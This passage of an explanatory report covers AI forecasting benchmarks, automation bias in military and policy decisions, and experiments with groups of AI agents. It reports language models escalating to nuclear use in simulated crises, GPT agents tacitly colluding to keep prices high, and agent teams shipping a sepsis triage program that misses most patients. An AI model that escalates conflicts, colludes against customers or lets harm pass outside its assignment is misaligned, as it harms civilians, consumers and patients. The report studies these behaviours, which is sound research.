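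These systems usually answer each question separately, so their answers can contradict each other. A system might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least five points than of winning by at least one, even though the first outcome includes the second. Yuan and colleagues had a model write questions related to each original one, such as its opposite, and trained a small model to revise the whole group of forecasts together. This reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or 9%. Without access to the original system's reasoning, the small model improved the score by only 3%, about as much as a purely mathematical correction that removed every contradiction. The contradictions therefore seem to come partly from evidence that the system used for one question and overlooked for another.

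Alexander also got forecasts on the question about colds from a second AI system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same published information, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

### How the best systems compare with people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continuing test of the same name that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts come in. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the human comparison, members of the public and expert forecasters (superforecasters) each answered 20 questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters beat every model in 2024.

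The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that by July 2026 systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a computer generates from records such as share prices, and half from "market questions", which the institute takes from forecasting and betting sites. Market questions more often need judgement about unusual events. On these, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

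But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026. In reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams, and had rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about the old human forecasts is sound. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had earlier made nearly the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. This matters less now that the leading systems combine several models.

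Metaculus recruits new human forecasts each season. It hides the forecasts of ten professionals from the bots, then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. The figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

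| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. It is wide enough that either team could have been somewhat better. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to attribute to chance.

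Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining bots' forecasts improves the score a lot, but only if the bots are good forecasters. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

The best systems are well ahead of ordinary forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a fairly simple Metaculus bot came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in the site's Spring 2026 Cup, which is open to the public. That is below the middle. It also came 33rd among all 1,130 entrants, but many of them answered only a few questions. More specialised systems did better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works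 with one of the companies that build such bots.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The evidence that they equal them is good, but whether they beat them depends more on the contest.

### Answers that leak into a test

A backtest is fair only if the forecaster has no information about what happened later, and Paleka and colleagues found that this is hard to guarantee. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include the question only because she had already died. A model with access to the date could therefore deduce that the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had been settled early in this way, as had at least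 10% in another dataset.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important.

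A model may also know about events after its training data supposedly ended. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the training cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When told that its cutoff was November, the model correctly said that Presidents Biden and Xi met on November 15. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November meeting.

Asking about future events avoids all of these problems, but researchers have to wait for the answers. ForecastBench and Metaculus both do this, so the 2026 results above don't depend on backtests. Paleka and colleagues had shown that leaks could explain the high scores in earlier work, but not that they did. Yuan and colleagues partly avoided these problems by using questions from after their models' release and limiting the search to news from before each question appeared, but they still relied on a search company's dates.

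### Copying the crowd

A system can still copy other people's forecasts when it is tested on events that haven't happened yet. If it finds a market price of 80% and forecasts 80%, it will do as well as the market without understanding the question. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster in ForecastBench had improved on the market prices supplied with the questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. None beat it by more than chance could explain, given the number of forecasters. Cassi's system and the median of the human superforecasters came close, but neither was shown to improve on the market.

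Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. The system's explanations cited market prices as a main source. In September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score on a single decision by less than 0.01.

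A copied forecast can still be useful to someone who hasn't seen the market. But governments often need forecasts on questions that no market covers, where a system that mainly copies would have nothing to copy. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much it improves on that forecast. This test would be much harder, and a better guide to how a system would do on its own.

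### Easy questions and rare disasters

Organisers need questions that will have a clear answer soon. Half of the 6,402 questions in the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed patterns. Giving equal weight to market questions limits the effect of these conflict questions on the overall score. But some market questions are also easy to look up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) notes that other questions are about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Language models are very good at collecting data and past frequencies, so these questions probably overstate their forecasting ability. A leader in a crisis may have hardly any comparable cases to look up.

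Luck can also decide who comes first. Suppose the answers to 20 questions all depend on an election that could go either way. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on one side at 90% scores either 0.01 or 0.81, which is worse on average, but if many gamblers enter, one of them will probably win. Metaculus reduces this problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing it with the professionals on another, though one election can still affect both sets.

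Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to test, although they matter most for the 2021 proposal. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% for every other question has an average score of 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events but a moderately good average of 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10 overall and ranks higher, because lower scores are better.

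The problem is worse for even rarer events. If a disaster has a 3% chance and a forecaster says 1%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than that of someone who correctly says 3%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 1,200 independent events, each with the same 3% chance. Older disasters would add cases, but the training data of today's models already includes their outcomes.

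Crowd forecasts are not a reliable standard either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowds were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Questions that nobody has asked

The organisers choose the questions in all these tests, whereas the advisory systems that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would find their own. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside added that such systems might also point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments test neither ability.

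They provide some indirect evidence. Cassi's system has to generate useful smaller questions before it can search, but its overall score doesn't show how much that step contributes. FutureSearch's answer about colds pointed out, without Alexander asking, that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a successful project might be unable to prove that it had halved them. That observation is helpful, but one example is not enough to test the system.

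Researchers could score a suggested question by how much its answer would improve a forecast. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance of war, and an adviser suggests finding out whether the neighbouring country has called up its reserves. There is a 20% chance that it has, in which case war is 30% likely. Otherwise, war is 5% likely. Knowing the answer would improve the minister's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. A question whose answer left the chance of war at 10% either way would score zero.

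This method needs good initial probabilities, and it doesn't account for what the adviser leaves out. Another test would give a system the papers that officials had before a past crisis and check whether it raised the point they missed. A fair version would need new cases, because the model's training data probably includes historians' judgments of any well-known crisis. The system would list its concerns in advance, and independent experts would compare them with the officials' own list and with what happened later.

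### What a good score is worth to a decision-maker

Forecasts with a better average score can be worse for a particular decision. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $50 million disaster is worth taking if the disaster has more than a 2% chance of happening. If the true chance is 3%, a forecast of 1% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score but leads the decision-maker to skip the precaution. If the true chance is 50%, a forecast of 60% adds 25 times as much but doesn't affect the decision, because both probabilities are well above 2%.

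Leaders also need to know how their own actions would change the outcome. A government that hears a border clash is 30% likely still doesn't know whether sending troops would make one more or less likely. Past records can mislead, because governments tend to send troops where a clash is already likely. In his November article, Alexander listed forecasts of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" among the abilities researchers still had to test. These forecasts are hard to score because a forecast of what would happen if the troops stayed home can't be checked if the government sends them.

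De Neufville argues that a probability alone has never been much use to decision-makers, who also need to know the reasons behind it and what might change it. AI systems may help with this even if they are no more accurate than the best human forecasters. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $8 and five minutes a question, an AI system would let an official ask about every option on the table and follow up on the answers, though this wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Asking more questions would also make the official more likely to encounter forecasts that contradict each other, a flaw that isn't penalised by tests that score each question separately.

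## How people and governments decide with machine advice

Accurate advice improves a decision only if people use it well. Suppose an official answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system will be right on 27% of all questions and only the official on 7%, so they will disagree on 34%. An official who always follows the system will be right 90% of the time, and one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will be right 80%. To beat 90%, the official has to be nearly four times as likely to overrule the system when it is wrong as when it is right.

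*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both can be deadly. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that the organisation using the missile had usually defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

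### Forecasters with an AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model helps ordinary people forecast. In November 2023, they asked 991 online volunteers to predict six numbers for the end of the year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. They gave each volunteer access to one of three assistants, chosen at random. Two were GPT-4 Turbo, one instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

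The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true number, then rescaled the errors so that they could average them across questions:

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the good assistant reduced the error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, seems to explain much of why the deliberately bad assistant helped as much as the good one. Some volunteers may have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin and guessed far too low, while the bad assistant pushed its users towards much higher numbers. Without that question, the good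 assistant did better than the bad one, though the researchers decided to leave it out only after seeing the data.

The averages also obscure one question on which bad advice may have done harm. The bad assistant's forecast for the rouble was 70% too high, and its users had a larger average error on that question than the control group (0.78 compared with 0.67). But users didn't simply copy the assistant's forecasts, because they did about as well as the control group on the migrants question, where its forecast was almost six times the true number.

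No group in this trial worked without AI, so the results can't rule out that the older model made the control group's forecasts worse, though Schoenegger and colleagues thought this unlikely. They also warned that the value of combining people and models might be temporary. They wrote that in chess a human partner meaningfully improved a computer's play only from about 1994 to 2004. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, so an ordinary user might do best to adopt these systems' forecasts unless the user has information the systems lack.

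### Who follows wrong advice?

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a more military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

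People's willingness to change an answer on an AI's advice varied with their background in AI. The estimated chance that they would change it was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often they were wrong to.

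In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%.

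The cadets' training may not explain the gap, because the researchers could not assign people to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The true gap may be even larger than the measured one, because someone who has already given the wrong answer can't be misled by wrong advice, and civilians probably started with a wrong answer more often.

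The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. Since the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, this would mean people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

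The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on its accuracy. Officers are right to consider testing, but doing so would protect them only if suppliers describe the testing honestly.

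### Statements that a group can accept

Leaders often have to reach agreement as well as estimate risks. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system for helping groups agree, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system runs a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements. The members choose a winner and criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

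In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of about six people and randomly chose one member of each as a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had no chance to revise their statements after criticism, so the experiment compared first drafts rather than the whole process.

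When the AI revised its statements in response to criticism, participants preferred the revised versions to the originals about two-thirds of the time. To check that they weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some groups wrote criticisms that the system never received. Revisions that used the criticisms still ranked higher. Group members' opinions also moved closer together during the process, which didn't happen when people only read one another's views.

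Agreement is useful in politics, but a group can agree on a bad decision. The Habermas Machine picks statements by predicted approval and doesn't check at that step whether they are true. If four ministers underestimate a danger and a fifth sees it, a statement that all five can accept might leave out the fifth minister's warning. The revision round offers some protection, because revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on the system. The essay also warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so some members could lose influence without anyone noticing.

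### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Some researchers have let language models make the decisions instead of humans. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

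Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent accidents.

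Players used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

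GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its five games without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

These results are weak evidence about the advice such models would give, because in the games the models had to play a leader. Payne gave one side a leader with a taste for risk, and in some scenarios the player was told that the opportunity might not come again. The rules also allowed a player to win. A model that plays this part convincingly may escalate because the part calls for it.

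Advising a president is a different task from playing these games. A model that plays recklessly could still answer well if asked for the strongest argument against a strike, and the president decides what to do with the answer. Suppose a president would escalate in 10% of crises without advice, and a model recommends escalation in a randomly chosen half of them. If the president gives in to one in five of the recommendations to escalate that they would otherwise reject, the share rises to 19%. If they always give in, it rises to 55%. The games don't measure how often a president would give in, and restraint in a game would be as weak a guide to a model's advice as recklessness is.

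The effect of framing seems more likely to carry over. An official who writes "we have until midnight" may get a different recommendation from one who doesn't mention the deadline. Researchers could easily test this by asking models for advice on the same crisis with and without a deadline, then showing the answers to experienced officials.

### A case report: the Minab school strike

The 2026 Iran war provides a single real case, and people still dispute what happened. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US airstrike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). About 120 of the dead were children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November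 2026).

US forces were using Maven, a system from the company Palantir that combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that, before the war in Iran, 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting unit that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek.

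Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Newsweek reported that officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

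The findings of the Pentagon's probe into the Iran school strike might settle some of this. Lawmakers had demanded them by July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still have relied too much on the machine, because automation bias affects people who approve or reject a machine's recommendations. The speed of the campaign also does not prove that people approved targets without reviewing them. A single team would have had less than 90 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, but 20 teams would have had almost half an hour for each, and some of the checking probably took place before the war.

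Outdated intelligence could also have misled analysts who had no AI. To blame the software, an investigator would need to know whether a slower human process would have caught the mistake. If the reviewers checked Maven's recommendation against the same outdated records that produced it, even careful reviewers could have missed the mistake.

### Why better advice could lead to more mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues saw two dangers in a good forecasting tool: people might rely on it too much, and they might take greater risks. The first has some experimental support. People have little reason to keep checking a machine they rarely see fail, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

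The two dangers can reinforce each other. Suppose a military headquarters reviews 100 proposed targets a day from a system that is right 90% of the time. Its staff distrust the system and catch half of its errors, so five mistaken strikes go ahead each day. A new system is right 99% of the time, but the staff catch only a fifth of its errors. At the old pace, there would be less than one mistaken strike a day. But if the commanders trust the system enough to review 1,000 targets a day, there will be eight, and more civilians may die even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake.

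This is only an illustration, and none of the human trials described here measured whether advice made people take bigger risks. To find out, researchers would have to let participants decide whether to accept each recommendation and also choose how many targets to attack or how much to stake on a forecast.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing over-reliance make users think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The Minab case suggests that independent verification also requires information the system hasn't used, such as a recent satellite image.

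Another possible remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so those trials can't measure how much it helps. They may also underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where people see the recommendation without first recording their own answer.

### From volunteers to cabinets and commands

The cadets are the closest of these participants to real commanders, and they took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. An officer who has worked with a reliable system for a year has had much more time to become complacent. Higher stakes could make the officer more careful, but exhaustion and fear could make the officer less careful.

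Governments also make decisions through organisations, where a recommendation may pass from an analyst to a commander to a minister, each assuming that someone else has checked it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require staff to trust a system more than they should, in which case training individuals to resist automation bias would achieve little. They suggest experiments with teams and with officers later in their careers.

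Unlike many cabinet decisions, the aircraft task also had a correct answer that participants could see. Ministers may want advice mainly to justify a choice they have already made, and an experiment that pays people for accuracy removes that motive.

Military exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. Organisers could randomly give half of the teams an AI adviser and plant a few wrong recommendations, much as DARPA planted flaws in software, then count how many the officers catch. They could also let the teams set their own pace, to see whether good advice makes them attack more. Cabinets face too few real crises for a trial of this kind, so the nearest substitute is probably an exercise with former ministers, who have experience of making government decisions.

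## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Governments face few real crises, but researchers can put a group of AI agents through the same situation hundreds of times. They give each agent a goal and something to share or compete over, such as the fish in a lake, a budget or a market. They also decide what the agents can do on each turn and whether the agents can talk to each other. Then they measure how well the group does, for instance by how long the fish last.

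What counts as doing well depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the possible failures into three kinds:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the two ambulance dispatchers.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Wars are one example, and an overfished lake is another.
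- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a price cartel.

The same report includes a small experiment on miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

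### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can get so used to one another that they fail with other partners. DeepMind built a set of tests called Melting Pot to check for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250. The agents, which are not language models, learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. They can practise there without limit, but they meet some of their partners only in the test. When the trained agents are in the majority, the test measures whether their behaviour still works after a few unfamiliar agents join. In other scenarios they are in the minority and have to adapt to how the existing group behaves.

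The main score is the average reward of the trained agents, so agents that exploit their partners can do well. Suppose three trained agents earn 10 each and leave two strangers with nothing, while a fairer group would have earned 8 for each of the five. The exploiters score 10 instead of 8, although the group's total reward is 30 instead of 40. Agapiou and colleagues chose this score partly because the total reward is always zero in purely competitive games, and they suggest also recording how the strangers fare.

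### One month at a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. All the catches happen at once, after which the agents see how much each one took and can talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the fish die out.

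| Catches in the first month | Fish left | Fish next month | Largest total catch that avoids a further decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 tons for one agent, 10 for the others | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 15 tons each | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 tons each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why this is a social dilemma. To bring the lake back to 100 tons, the group has to cut its next catch to 30 tons, or 6 each. The greedy agent gains 10 tons and then loses 4, for a net gain of 6. The other four lose 4 tons each, and the group loses 10 in total.

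Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, with the same arithmetic. They ran each model five times in each version and counted how often the resource lasted the full 12 months. It lasted in 8 of 15 runs with GPT-4o, the best model, 7 with Claude 3 Opus and 1 with GPT-4. Most other models usually used everything up within a month or two. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons each, when they could have had 120 over the year.

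Overuse rose by about 22% when the researchers stopped four of the better models from communicating. Reminding the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount made it last four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also stated the safe amount, so it may have worked mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate that amount. When models had to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time.

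In another test, a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, a difference that chance could easily explain. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others objected.

### Reputation across generations

The fishers meet every month, so they can respond to greed directly. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied agents that never meet the same partner twice. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them can give some of their units to a partner, who receives double the amount. After 12 rounds, the richest six survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment runs for ten generations.

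Giving makes the group richer, but every gift also strengthens a rival for survival. It pays only if later partners reward a good reputation. Suppose a gift costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and donors know a partner's record with probability q. Free riders can't take over a group that gives only to partners with a good record if:

q × b > c

Here b is twice c, so donors have to know the record more than half the time. But records can mislead, because an agent that refused to help a miser looks like a miser itself unless others know whom it refused. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed donors what the partner had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. When they showed only one step, cooperation among Claude agents increased less.

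Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little, and GPT-4o groups became less generous. By the tenth generation, a typical Claude strategy opened by giving 62%, and a typical GPT-4o strategy opened by giving 6%. In another version, agents could give up units to destroy twice as many of a partner's. Claude agents hardly ever did so and ended up with more units on average, while Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer.

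Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50–54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of early generosity to start cooperating, but five runs are too few to establish that.

It is also unclear whether selection caused the change, because new Claude agents might write more generous strategies than the ones they read, no matter which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and includes a comparison group without selection in its own experiment.

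### Sellers that keep prices high

In a market, AI agents can succeed at customers' expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but the two couldn't exchange messages. They were instructed to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the other firm.

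Agents running on GPT-4 still charged more than the competitive price, the level at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected the results. Agents whose instructions repeated that profit was important together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. Those whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

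Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. The tendency therefore persisted despite two years of progress in the models.

The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's profit margin. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much. These effects are real but small. The agents also tended weakly to follow each other's price changes, as they would if they were punishing price cuts. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one agent went with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. A response that small would hardly deter price cuts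 by itself, so something else probably helps to keep prices up.

In the repeated game between two shops, impatience makes high prices harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69. They didn't say how much better, so the agents may still have been patient enough to sustain high prices.

Agents can also collude by dividing up a market, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several goods to sell. Honest sellers may find such collusion hard to detect by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel, it answered that it would not.

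### Teams in which nobody takes charge

A company might also use many agents for one job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

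Most teams of agents chose a more dangerous balance than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The team therefore caught at most 41% of cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less to prevent harm because someone else could do it. Each programmer wrote one part, so often nobody ran the whole program on patient records. An agent that did notice missed patients might not act because the problem was outside its assignment. This failure is hard to fix by improving each agent separately, because staying within an assignment is usually sensible.

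The researchers had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Adjusting for all three removed 84% of the single agent's advantage, but testing and noticing removed only about 30%. Most of the rest depended on whether any agent tried to fix the problem, which is almost the same thing as the outcome, so the 84% explains less than it appears to.

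Experiments that changed how the team worked give stronger evidence. When the manager had to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, teams tested more and did better with most models. Adding a written safety specification for the whole system brought teams back to about the single agent's level with every model. Neither ordinary reviews nor reviews focused on safety reliably helped.

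In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance popularity against misinformation. Having both a lead and a specification again worked best, though teams of Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the standard, but a program that catches more sepsis costs more to run, and a hospital might prefer a different balance from either the single agent's or the team's.

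### One agent for each user

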